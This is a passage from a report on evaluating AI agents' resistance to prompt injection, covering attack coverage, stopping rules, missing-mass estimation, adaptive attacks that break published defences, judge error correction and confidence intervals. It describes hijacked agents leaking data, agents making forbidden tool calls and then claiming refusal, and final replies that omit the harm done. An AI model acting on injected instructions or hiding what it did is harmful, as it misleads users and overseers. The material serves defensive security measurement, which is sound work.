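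Every added dimension multiplies the number of cells. With ten attack types, five languages and three lengths of interaction, the email assistant's 48 cells become 7,200. Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values at least once. Here that takes at least 80 scenarios, because there are 80 pairs of harmful action and attack type. This is feasible, but it can miss a weakness that appears only when three values combine, such as a certain attack type in a certain language through a calendar invitation. Even a full grid omits any entry point that its designers didn't think of.

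### Testing until new successes stop

A team could instead keep testing until it stops finding new successful attacks. The Arena provides the best available evidence on how this would work, because its attackers kept going for so long.

The competition ran for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants attacked 13 models from nine developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools such as shopping or home-automation services, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a graphical interface. Dziemian and colleagues left four scenarios from a trial round out of their final results, so most of their figures cover 37. The organisers hid the models' names from participants and asked vendors to turn off external filters, so the results describe models more than finished products.

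After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successful attacks in about 272,000 attempts. Participants broke every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By type of agent, the rates were 2.5% for coding, 3.1% for graphical interfaces and 4.8% for tool calling. Opus 4.5 looks less secure when judged by the number of scenarios broken. Participants found at least one successful attack on it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

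The success rates compare the models imperfectly because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence. Dziemian and colleagues point out that most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and that the number of attackers had no clear correlation with the success rate. This makes the ranking of the models more credible, but it doesn't show that the attackers were equally skilled or tried equally hard.

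For every model, the cumulative number of successes rose roughly in a straight line as attempts accumulated. The curve would flatten if testing were exhausting an agent's weaknesses, but none flattened, even for models that received well over 10,000 attempts. A rule to stop testing when successes stopped would never have ended this competition, and the total number of successes depended largely on how long people kept trying.

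Stopping after a run of failures is worse, because the sooner a team gives up, the more likely it is to report no successes. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 0.5% chance of success, a team that stopped after 100 failures would have had a 61% chance of finding nothing. In practice, discoveries also come in bursts. For several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the curve became steeper somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a working strategy and were reusing it. A team that stopped at 3,000 attempts would have missed the change.

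The straight lines do not prove that agents have an endless supply of different weaknesses, because the curves count successes of any kind, and participants could score again by changing a few words in a working attack. Dziemian and colleagues found one group of 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. For judging coverage, these are closer to one discovery than to 63. All 63 came from one person, and without that person the other participants might not have made the discovery.

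A better stopping rule would therefore track how many new types of success, or newly broken scenarios, the team finds as it makes more attempts. New finds can become rare while the total number of successes keeps rising. The team then needs to estimate how many types or breakable scenarios it has not yet found.

### Estimating what the testers have not seen

Statisticians call this the missing-mass problem. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) traces it to ecology, where a researcher who has caught some animals wants to know the chance that the next one belongs to a new species. The usual answer is the Good-Turing estimate. According to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012), I. J. Good and Alan Turing addressed a similar question while working on Enigma ciphers in the Second World War.

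Suppose the email assistant's testers have collected 40 successful attacks and sorted them by type. Six of the types occur exactly once, and the other 34 successes belong to types that occur at least twice. The estimate is

chance that the next success is of a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ successes = 6 ÷ 40 = 15%.

To see why, set aside one of the 40 successes and check whether its type appears among the other 39. If you do this for each success in turn, treating it as the next one found, the six one-off types have no match, so 15% of the successes are of a type not seen in the others.

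The 15% applies to successful attempts, not all attempts, so if 6% of attempts succeed, the chance that the next attempt is a success of a new type is about 0.9%. The 15% also does not show how many types remain undiscovered, since it could consist of one fairly common type or hundreds of rare ones.

The estimate also depends on how testers define a type. If they treat every difference in wording as a new type, all 40 successes are one-offs and the estimate is 100%. If they put everything under "prompt injection", the estimate is 0%. The definition should fit the purpose, so a developer might count two attacks as the same type if the same fix would stop both.

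Forty successes are also very few. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz on the error of the estimate. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error from a sample of N is no more than

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N).

For N = 40 and 95% confidence, the bound on the error is 83 percentage points. The actual error will usually be much smaller, because the bound has to hold for any distribution of types, but a bound this wide gives the team almost no protection. Lowering it to ten points would take about 2,600 successes.

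Testers who check the estimate after every batch and stop when it seems low enough are more likely to stop on a lucky fluctuation. Ordinary error bounds don't account for this because they assume a sample size chosen in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper bound that remains valid however often the team checks it. The method works like a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure has fallen below a threshold. The bettor loses money when a new kind of failure appears and wins some when a session passes without one, and testing can stop once the winnings are too large to attribute to luck.

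Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to conclude with 95% confidence that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure. These were ordinary failures in normal use, and 10% is a loose standard for security.

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that successful attacks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and that the next one will come from it too. This is more reasonable for animals caught in traps, which don't know which species the researcher has already recorded, than for deliberate attackers, who may know what the developer has fixed and will look for something else.

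If the assistant's developer blocked every type of attack that the testers found, and future attackers picked their methods as the testers did, the success rate would fall from 6% to about 0.9%. But attackers who find that the known types no longer work will use only other types, and the 15% figure does not measure how often those attempts succeed.

Li and colleagues state that their guarantee can hold when the tasks in the test differ from those in real use, but only if the tester knows the ratio between the two distributions and that ratio has an upper limit. When the difference comes from attackers, the tester has no such ratio. Li and colleagues write that the problem would be "hopeless" if the chance of a new failure could change arbitrarily from one draw to the next, because past results would carry no information about future ones. Their method also ignores how severe a failure is,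 so it counts catastrophes and minor failures equally.

The assumption can also fail during the test. When participants reuse their own successful attacks, as many in the Arena did, types that would have appeared once appear repeatedly. This lowers the Good-Turing estimate and makes the search look more complete than it is. A low estimate is therefore a weak reason to stop testing, though a high one is still a good reason to continue.

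### Why fixed attack sets age

A static attack set tests every agent against the same attacks, is easy to rerun, and lets a developer see whether a new version has become worse. But its attacks worked on certain agents at a certain time. As developers fix the weaknesses these attacks exploit or train on similar examples, the success rate falls, even if the agent is no harder for a new attacker to hijack.

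CAISI's experiments show this for a single model. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor, and a static test would have shown only this improvement. Attack success rose from 11% to 81% only when CAISI and its British colleagues wrote new attacks. They developed these attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace and measured success on the rest, so the 81% does not come from tailoring attacks to the test tasks. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, which simulate travel booking, Slack and banking, so an attacker may not need to know much about the victim's setup.

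Repeating attacks without changing them also raised the average success rate, from 57% to 80% when CAISI made 25 attempts at each of its five harmful tasks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same pattern in 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. They attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to work. The methods included a search program that repeatedly altered the most promising attacks, a language model trained through trial and error to write attacks, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, the attack success rate rose above 90%.

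Two of the defences use prompts to help the model distinguish the user's request from outside text. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the search program succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with the static attacks to 96% with the search program. PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters that scan for suspicious text, let through 71% of attacks.

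These figures are not forecasts of real attacks, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in the tests of filters, gave their search program the filter's confidence score, which an outsider often can't get. They also used different benchmarks for different defences and say the numbers are not necessarily comparable. The figures do show that a near-zero rate on a small static set gives very little assurance. In the team's experience, defences with such scores are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

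How quickly an attack set becomes outdated depends partly on where its attacks came from. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the Arena on all 13 models. None of the attacks that had broken the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, whereas the 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. A set collected from weak models will therefore make a strong model look almost perfect. A set collected from the strongest available model should stay informative for longer, but 44 attacks is little evidence for this, and such a set will be very small because few attacks succeed against a strong model.

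Adaptive tests also have a drawback. Each agent faces different attacks, so a difference between two ratings may reflect the attackers' performance rather than the agents' security. The practical solution is to run both kinds of test, using a static set to track changes between versions and an adaptive test to check how far the static result can be trusted. Keeping the static set secret makes it useful for longer but doesn't help against attackers who invent new attacks.

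### Testing up to a stated budget

Under the remaining standard, the testers decide how much effort an attacker might spend, spend that much themselves, and report what happened. They don't need to know what they have missed. For the email assistant, they might report that two experienced testers spent 40 hours each, knew all the safeguards, saw every tool call the agent made, and got it to leak mail in three scenarios.

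The budget has to cover the attacker's training and knowledge as well as the number of tries. Gray Swan's two automated attackers each had 200 tries per scenario against Opus 5, but the one with longer and more varied training did far better. Against MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time to check for hijacking, Nasr and colleagues' search program succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with it. Human skill is harder to include in a budget. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search program succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

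Nasr and colleagues would object to a small budget. They argue that evaluators should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power, and that a defence doesn't count as secure if an attacker can break it within a day using a cluster of ordinary graphics processors. In their view, even a serious attempt that fails to break a defence doesn't prove it robust. That is the right standard for a researcher who claims that a defence works. A buyer may need to know something narrower, for example whether the agent will resist criminals who send the same email to thousands of companies and move on. A test with a modest budget is enough for that, as long as the rating includes the budget and nobody presents the result as resistance to a determined attacker.

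A budget alone doesn't ensure breadth, since the two testers could spend all 80 hours on forwarding emails. It works best with a grid, where testers put a minimum effort into each cell and spend the remaining time on whatever looks promising. The 48-cell grid would take 960 attempts at 20 per cell, slightly fewer than the 1,000 that left 39 cells empty. The team should also publish the grid with its gaps, so that a buyer whose staff work mostly in shared documents can see whether those were tested.

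Attack budgets also become outdated, because the same money buys a stronger attack every year. A finding that an agent withstood $10,000 worth of attacks should therefore include the date of the test.

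## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A security rating counts only the attacks that the judge records as successes. The judge may be a text matcher, a program that inspects what the agent did, a language model or a person, and each makes different kinds of mistakes. A judge that works for chatbots can fail badly on agents, because agents do harm through their actions as well as their words.

### Matching text

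The simplest judge searches the reply for certain phrases, such as "I cannot", and records a failed attack if it finds one. This takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same text, but it can miss a successful attack when the agent says it refuses and then carries out the request anyway.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models tools for work in fields such as finance and law, then used jailbreaks to ask for forbidden data. Every model sometimes made the forbidden tool call and then refused in its final reply. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal that contained no private data. In 211 of those runs, it had already made the forbidden call. A text matcher would have recorded all 211 as failed attacks. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) also reports, across 2,304 prompts, that chat refusals were a poor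 guide to what models did with tools.

The agent's final reply may also omit the harm. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026), only one attack succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.6 Terra. The model sent data to the attacker, but its final reply mentioned only that the requested task was complete. One case can't show how common this is, but it is reason not to rely on the final reply alone when deciding whether an attack succeeded.

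### Checking actions and their effects

A program that reads the log of tool calls avoids this problem, provided it uses the right rule for counting a success. Shaw audited a benchmark whose judge recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, regardless of what the agent did with it. In many scenarios the user's own task needed the same tool, so an agent that ignored the injection and ran the user's database query counted as hijacked. Shaw scored 258 logged runs under two rules. Checking only the tool's name gave 56 successes (21.7%), while also checking the arguments, such as the recipient's address, gave three (1.2%).

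The benchmark's software also failed to deliver 39 of its 43 attacks, leaving the agent with only the default content, but still counted each run as an attempt. With both faults fixed, the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell from the reported 62.8% to zero in 43 attacks.

Checks on tool-call arguments can also be too narrow. The invented email assistant's judge, for example, missed the runs that marked the whole inbox as read. Argument checks also miss attacks that change no tool call. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes an injection that makes an agent summarise a $500 invoice as $50. The agent reads the right file and writes the summary the user wanted, but with the wrong amount.

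The checks can also flag legitimate work. Cartagena and Teixeira ran 3,887 control runs in which the user asked only for permitted data, and their checks flagged 3.8% of them. The rate was zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, which tended to call more tools than it needed. In one run, DeepSeek looked up the setting the user had asked about and then fetched the entire configuration.

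Other programs examine the final state of the environment, such as files, mailboxes and accounts. They catch harm by any route, including the fully read inbox, but miss actions that don't change that state. An agent that sends a password to an outside server may leave every local file unchanged, so testers need the network log too. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in AI-written code, where only an execution trace distinguishes two programs. Given a malicious file path, both return the same output and exit code, but one tries to open the forbidden file before failing and the other rejects the path.

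INFUSE, the benchmark for command-line agents, scores each run with both programmed checks and a model judge, and the two disagree on 10.8% of runs. Only the judge recorded a success in 3,367 runs, and only the checks did in 1,022. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 50 of these disagreements. When only the judge recorded a success, the agent had usually started on the attacker's goal without finishing. When only the checks recorded one, the agent had usually taken an action it would have taken anyway, such as writing a file, that happened to match the pattern a check looks for.

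### Unfinished attacks and incompetent agents

Many of these disagreements are about how to define success. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, the agents engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of cases but completed the attacker's goal in only 17.1%. A publisher could call either figure the attack success rate. *LivePI* (2026) uses a model judge to decide separately whether the agent took steps towards the attacker's instructions and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Publishing both results is better than choosing one, because an agent that tries to steal a file but gets the path wrong may get it right next time.

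An attack can also fail because the agent isn't competent enough to carry it out. Shaw gave each model ten trivial tool-use tasks, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten because it wrote ordinary text instead of tool calls. Almost any attack that needs a tool call would fail against it, so Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable. Llama 3.1 8B's zero is more informative, although it applies only to the 43 fixed attacks tested. The model opened the injected content in 41 of them and completed the user's task in 72% of attacked runs.

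Attacks on more capable agents can also fail because the agent makes an error. In *The Agent in the Middle* (2026), three coding agents each carried 38 to 40 of 44 web attacks through to their harmful result. The small differences between agents came from malformed calls, abandoned calls and similar failures, which also disrupted legitimate tasks. None came from an agent selectively rejecting malicious requests.

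Inaction is harder to interpret. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of Cartagena and Teixeira's jailbreak runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools. That may be too harsh, because excluding the runs without tool calls also excludes every outright refusal, which is the right response to a jailbreak. A team can distinguish caution from passivity by also giving the agent similar but legitimate tasks and publishing the completion rate beside the attack success rate.

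### Model judges and people

A language model can read the whole log and detect a false summary or a half-finished theft, even if no programmed rule covers it. Accuracy depends on the model and on what it has to decide.

INFUSE's headline rates come from a single judge, GPT-4o-mini. Nguyen and colleagues had three people label 219 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. GPT-4o-mini missed 24 of the 60 runs that people labelled as compromised, and wrongly flagged 13 of the other 151 that could be scored. A majority vote of three models from different companies found about 95% of the compromised runs. Missing 40% of compromises is a poor result, although GPT-4o-mini's errors are probably less frequent across the full benchmark, because the sample deliberately included extra runs on which the models disagreed.

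Model judges seem to do better when the question is narrow. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), code checks the tool calls and their arguments, and a model reads only what code can't interpret, such as the body of emails to one recipient. The model answers a yes-or-no question three times, and the majority answer is used. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) uses a model only for runs that a check of the final state can't settle. A human expert agreed with the model on 70 of 76 such runs, which is encouraging because these were the hard ones.

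Patir and colleagues give their judge the code, the attack, the execution trace and the outcome the attack must not achieve. On 307 cases they labelled by hand, a small model judged about as well as two stronger ones. Its reliability varied by type of vulnerability and was lowest for code injection and SQL injection, though there were only five or six cases of each.

Researchers usually check other judges against human labels, but people disagree too. *ASPI* (2026) measures agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. In one ambiguous test condition, kappa was 0.80 among three human raters and 0.91 between two model judges. The models' higher agreement doesn't mean they are more accurate, because they can make the same mistake. A model can also reach different verdicts on the same evidence, for example when the evidence comes in a different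 order.

### The Garak study

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurement of how much the judge matters. They studied Garak, the open-source scanner, 82% of whose built-in judges are rule-based. They ran 25 of its attack categories against three chat models (Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and GPT-5 mini), with up to 100 prompts per category and three runs per model, and collected about 23,000 responses. They then scored the same responses with Garak's own judges and with Grok 4.1, which they had given general instructions for recognising a successful attack, so any difference in the scores came from the judges.

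The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six of those categories. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category, where Garak's score depended almost entirely on the choice of judge.

To compare the judges' accuracy in the 22 unstable categories, Erez and colleagues took reference labels from another model, GPT-5.2, which worked through a series of checks without seeing the earlier verdicts. Garak's judges matched 72% of these labels and Grok 4.1 matched 89%. Garak's rules did better in four categories, so the best combination replaced only 17 of the 22 judges and matched 89.9% of the labels. Using Grok 4.1 throughout added $5.25 to the cost of a scan, a small price for the improvement.

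Accuracy here means agreement with GPT-5.2, so it depends on how good GPT-5.2's labels are. The first author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2's labels on 93%. Ten of the 14 disagreements were attacks that GPT-5.2 labelled as successes and the author didn't. This checks the overall figures reasonably well but is weak evidence for any single category, because the labels average only eight for each of the 25 categories and all come from one person involved in the study. Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.2 also both worked from general instructions, which may have made their labels agree more with each other than with rules written for a specific attack.

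Erez and colleagues also report that scores could shift by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. They calculated this range by adding and subtracting the share of responses in a category on which Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed. A score would move that far only if every disagreement changed it in the same direction. In practice some would cancel out, so 33 points is closer to a worst case than to a typical error.

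### How judge errors change a rating

Two error rates determine how far a judge distorts a rating. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge records as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly records as successes. If the true success rate is 10%, then in 1,000 attempts the judge records TPR × 100 real successes and FPR × 900 false ones. In general,

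measured ASR = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

The judge for the hypothetical email assistant detected six of the 24 successful attacks and labeled no failed attacks as successful, so its TPR was 25% and its FPR was zero. The formula gives 0.25 × 24% = 6%, which is the published rating.

Chouldechova and colleagues apply the formula to two equally secure systems. Attacks succeed against both 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. But the measured success rate is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. The judge misses more successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second, a difference that can't be seen from its accuracy alone.

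Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found that two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. Attack methods can also cause errors, since some jailbreaks add strings of gibberish, which may provoke confused answers that a judge mistakes for compliance.

For agents that resist most attacks, false positives are the main concern. The table shows what a fairly good judge, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, would report.

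| True rate | Measured ASR | Share of recorded successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 69% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 30% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 8% |
| 50% | 46% | 2% |

At a true rate of 1%, 10,000 attempts contain 100 successes and 9,900 failures. The judge records 90 of the successes and 198 of the failures as successes, so more than two-thirds of its recorded successes are false. Even if it recorded all 100 real successes, the false ones would still outnumber them. An agent that is ten times as secure, with a true rate of 0.1%, would have a measured rate of 2.1% instead of 2.9%, and a buyer could easily dismiss the difference.

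### Correcting the measured rate

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

true rate = (measured ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists have long used this correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It recovers 50% for both of Chouldechova and colleagues' systems: (46% − 16%) ÷ (76% − 16%) for the first and (60% − 30%) ÷ (90% − 30%) for the second.

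The correction works only with error rates measured on the system being rated. If a team measured them on the first system and applied them to the second, it would get (60 − 16) ÷ (76 − 16), or 73%, for the second. The two systems would then appear to be 23 points apart, compared with 14 before the correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case with two models answering biology exam questions. Using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better.

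*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge's error rates carry over to a new set of responses if its verdict depends only on whether the response is truly correct. Reusing those rates would save a lot of labelling, but the false-positive rates of 0% and 14.2% in Cartagena and Teixeira's control runs are a good reason not to assume that they carry over for agents.

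A corrected success rate below zero is a sign that the judge's error rates were different on the runs being corrected. On the runs that people labelled for INFUSE, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of about 9%. Correcting Claude Sonnet 4.6's measured rate of 3.2% with these figures gives a true rate of about −11%. The judge flagged only 3.2% of that model's runs in total, so its false positive rate on them must have been far below 9%.

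Even the right error rates are only estimates. The denominator, TPR − FPR, magnifies any error in them, and Fiedler advises treating all results with more caution when it is small. For m₁ hand-labelled successes, m₀ hand-labelled failures and n attempts in the test, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate t as approximately

[ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − t)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + t² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] ÷ (TPR − FPR)².

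Suppose the judge with a 90% TPR and a 2% FPR marks 2.9% of 10,000 attempts as successful, and the team estimated those error rates from 50 labelled successes and 500 labelled failures. The corrected rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from zero to about 2.4%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from estimating the FPR on only 500 failures, so labelling more failures would narrow the interval far more than running another 10,000 attacks.

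### Checking a judge by hand

Before labelling anything, the team writes a rule for what counts as a success, including how to treat unfinished attacks, and confirms that the attacks reached the agent. It then draws a separate sample for each agent and type of attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend for reporting judge errors. Each sample has to include recorded failures as well as recorded successes, because any successes the judge missed were recorded as failures. At least two people label each run from the full log without seeing the judge's verdict, and settle disagreements using the written rule.

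Suppose the judge records 60 successes in 1,000 attempts of one type on one agent. The team labels all 60, along with 200 of the 940 recorded failures chosen at random. It finds that 45 of the 60 successes are real and that two of the 200 failures were actually successes. Two in 200 implies about nine missed successes among all 940, so the attack really succeeded about 54 times. The judge's TPR is about 45 ÷ 54, or 83%. Without scaling up the two missed successes, the team would get 45 ÷ 47, or 96%. The FPR is the 15 false successes divided by roughly 946 real failures, or 1.6%.

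The correction then gives a true rate of 5.4%, close to the measured 6% because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Two missed successes are too few to estimate the total number missed precisely, and a 95% interval for that number puts the true rate between roughly 5% and 8%. The team should publish the measured rate, both error rates, and the corrected rate with its interval.

A team that can't label results for every agent can still report a range for the true attack success rate. If earlier checks on similar agents found that the judge's TPR ranged from 60% to 95% and its FPR from 0% to 4%, a measured rate of 6% could correspond to a true rate from 2% to 10%. Another agent with a measured rate of 9% from the same judge might then be no less secure.

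## Deciding how many scenarios and runs are enough

Even with a perfect judge, a rating depends partly on chance. The hypothetical email assistant's 6% came from six successes in 100 attempts, and another 100 attempts might have produced three or ten. How far off the 6% could be depends on how the team divided the attempts between scenarios and repeat runs. Here, it ran 20 scenarios five times each.

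### Two sources of chance

The team could have written 20 different scenarios, some of them easier for the attacker. The agent could also have behaved differently on any one run. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance of an average over n tasks with T runs each as

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT).

Here σ_b² measures how much success rates differ between scenarios, and σ_w² measures how much results differ between runs of the same scenario. More runs per scenario shrink only the second term. If the team reran its 20 scenarios a thousand times, it would know almost exactly how the agent behaves in them, but it would learn nothing more about how typical those scenarios are.

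Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) works through a case in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Running each item a second time cuts the total variance by a third, but even unlimited runs can't cut it by more than two-thirds. Adding scenarios can keep reducing it toward zero. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to divide 400 runs when the variance between tasks (σ_b²) is five times the variance between runs of the same task (σ_w²). They calculate that 100 tasks with four runs each have a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

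A rating can be stable between runs and still be imprecise. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports three runs of the same 60 attack cases, in which the number of successes varied by at most one in 27 of 30 categories. This is good evidence that luck on individual runs had little effect, but it doesn't show how much the success rate would change with a different set of 60 cases.

Some testers reduce the variation between runs by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Miller advises against this because it changes the system under test. It can also increase the variance between items, since an item that the model gets right 60% of the time may become one it always gets right. In one of Miller's examples, this variance triples.

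Only some users of a security rating need to account for the choice of scenarios. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 post, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's own questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. More runs give a more precise estimate of performance on the benchmark's own questions, which is enough for a developer tracking versions on a fixed set of attacks. A buyer needs to know performance on the wider population, and those estimates have larger margins of error. NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population.

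### When no attack succeeds

Suppose a team makes n independent trials and no attack succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, so

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n.

| Clean independent trials | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
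|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 2,995 | 0.09997% | 0.1002% |

A team therefore needs 299 trials with no successful attacks to claim a success rate below 1%, and 2,995 to claim one below 0.1%. If one attack succeeds, the team needs 473 trials in total to support the 1% claim, so it can't dismiss the success as a fluke and stop at 299.

In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 in auto mode, no attempt succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, which gives an upper limit on the success rate of 2.3% of scenarios. The limit would be 0.23% of attempts if all 1,290 attempts were independent, but they weren't, because each scenario was attempted ten times.

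The usual textbook interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), fails when there are no successes, because its margin is then zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such intervals are usually far too narrow on small benchmarks and recommend alternatives for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. One common alternative is the Wilson interval, which never extends below zero. For six successes in 100 independent attempts, it runs from 2.8% to 12.5%, compared with 1.3% to 10.7% for the textbook interval. Intervals from very small tests are wide whatever the method. In *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of healthcare agents, a 20% success rate in 20 attacks has an interval of roughly 8% to 42%.

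### Runs that share a scenario

Ten runs of one scenario provide less information than one run of each of ten scenarios, because their results tend to agree. The correlation ρ measures this agreement. It is zero if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and one if every run of a scenario has the same result. With m runs per scenario, the variance of the average is larger than for independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

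design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 50 scenarios, 10 runs each and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2. The 500 runs therefore provide as much information as about 61 independent trials (500 ÷ 8.2). If all 500 were clean, the upper limit would be roughly 5% (3/61), not 0.6% (3/500). Even unlimited runs of the same 50 scenarios would provide only as much information as 62.5 independent trials. The same 500 runs would provide much more information if they were spread over more scenarios.

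| Scenarios | Runs each | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 61 |
| 100 | 5 | 119 |
| 250 | 2 | 278 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 |

One run per scenario is the most efficient design for estimating the average rate, but it can't be used to estimate ρ, so two or three runs per scenario are often a sensible compromise. A team that wants to know how often a persistent attacker succeeds still needs many attempts per scenario. New scenarios also take people time to write, while reruns need only computing time.

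Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a model's average score varies when maths problems are generated from shared templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The simple design-effect formula underestimated the growth in the standard deviation by up to 21%, because it doesn't account for the small pool of templates the problems came from.

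Mustahsan and colleagues measured correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 for agents on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need reasoning and tools, so 0.8 is somewhat high. Attack tests can have much lower correlations and still have a large design effect if they make many attempts per scenario. In Anthropic's July computer-use test, every successful attack on Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios. Treating all 2,800 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. Calculating it from the 14 scenario rates gives 0.54 points, as large as the success rate. The larger error implies a correlation of only about 0.07, but with 200 attempts per scenario the design effect is 15, so the 2,800 attempts give less information than 190 independent ones would.

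Even that estimate is rough, because it depends on a single broken scenario. If the 14 scenarios were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of scenarios that this attacker could break within 200 attempts would run from 0.2% to 34%.

The interval around the email assistant's 6% also widens, to roughly 2% to 20%. Four of its six successes came from one scenario and the other two from two different scenarios, so its 100 attempts are about as informative as 33 independent ones.

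Scenarios can also come in groups. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversational attacks on agents with tools, has 17 scenario families with nine versions each. It gives both ordinary Wilson intervals and intervals from a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole families at random and records how much the average changes. This method also fails when there are very few groups. In Qiu's tests, its 95% intervals contained the right score only 85% of the time with ten templates, and never when all the tasks in a coding benchmark came from one code repository. Qiu's remedy is to estimate the correlation from earlier results on the same kind of test.

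Runs can also be correlated because their attacks come from the same attacker. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed attacks from a public competition against a simulated payment agent, with and without a check from Uchibeke's company that blocks payments to recipients outside an approved list. With the check, none of 69,297 runs sent money to a forbidden recipient, which gives an upper limit of 0.0043% per run on the rate of such payments. But the attacks came from only 790 sessions, and the limit per session is 0.38%, almost 90 times as high.

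Uchibeke quotes the higher figure, and the results without the check support that choice. The 140 forbidden payments in those runs came from 24 sessions, and 67 of them came from one session. The total could have been much different if a few of the competitors had been other people.

### Comparing two agents

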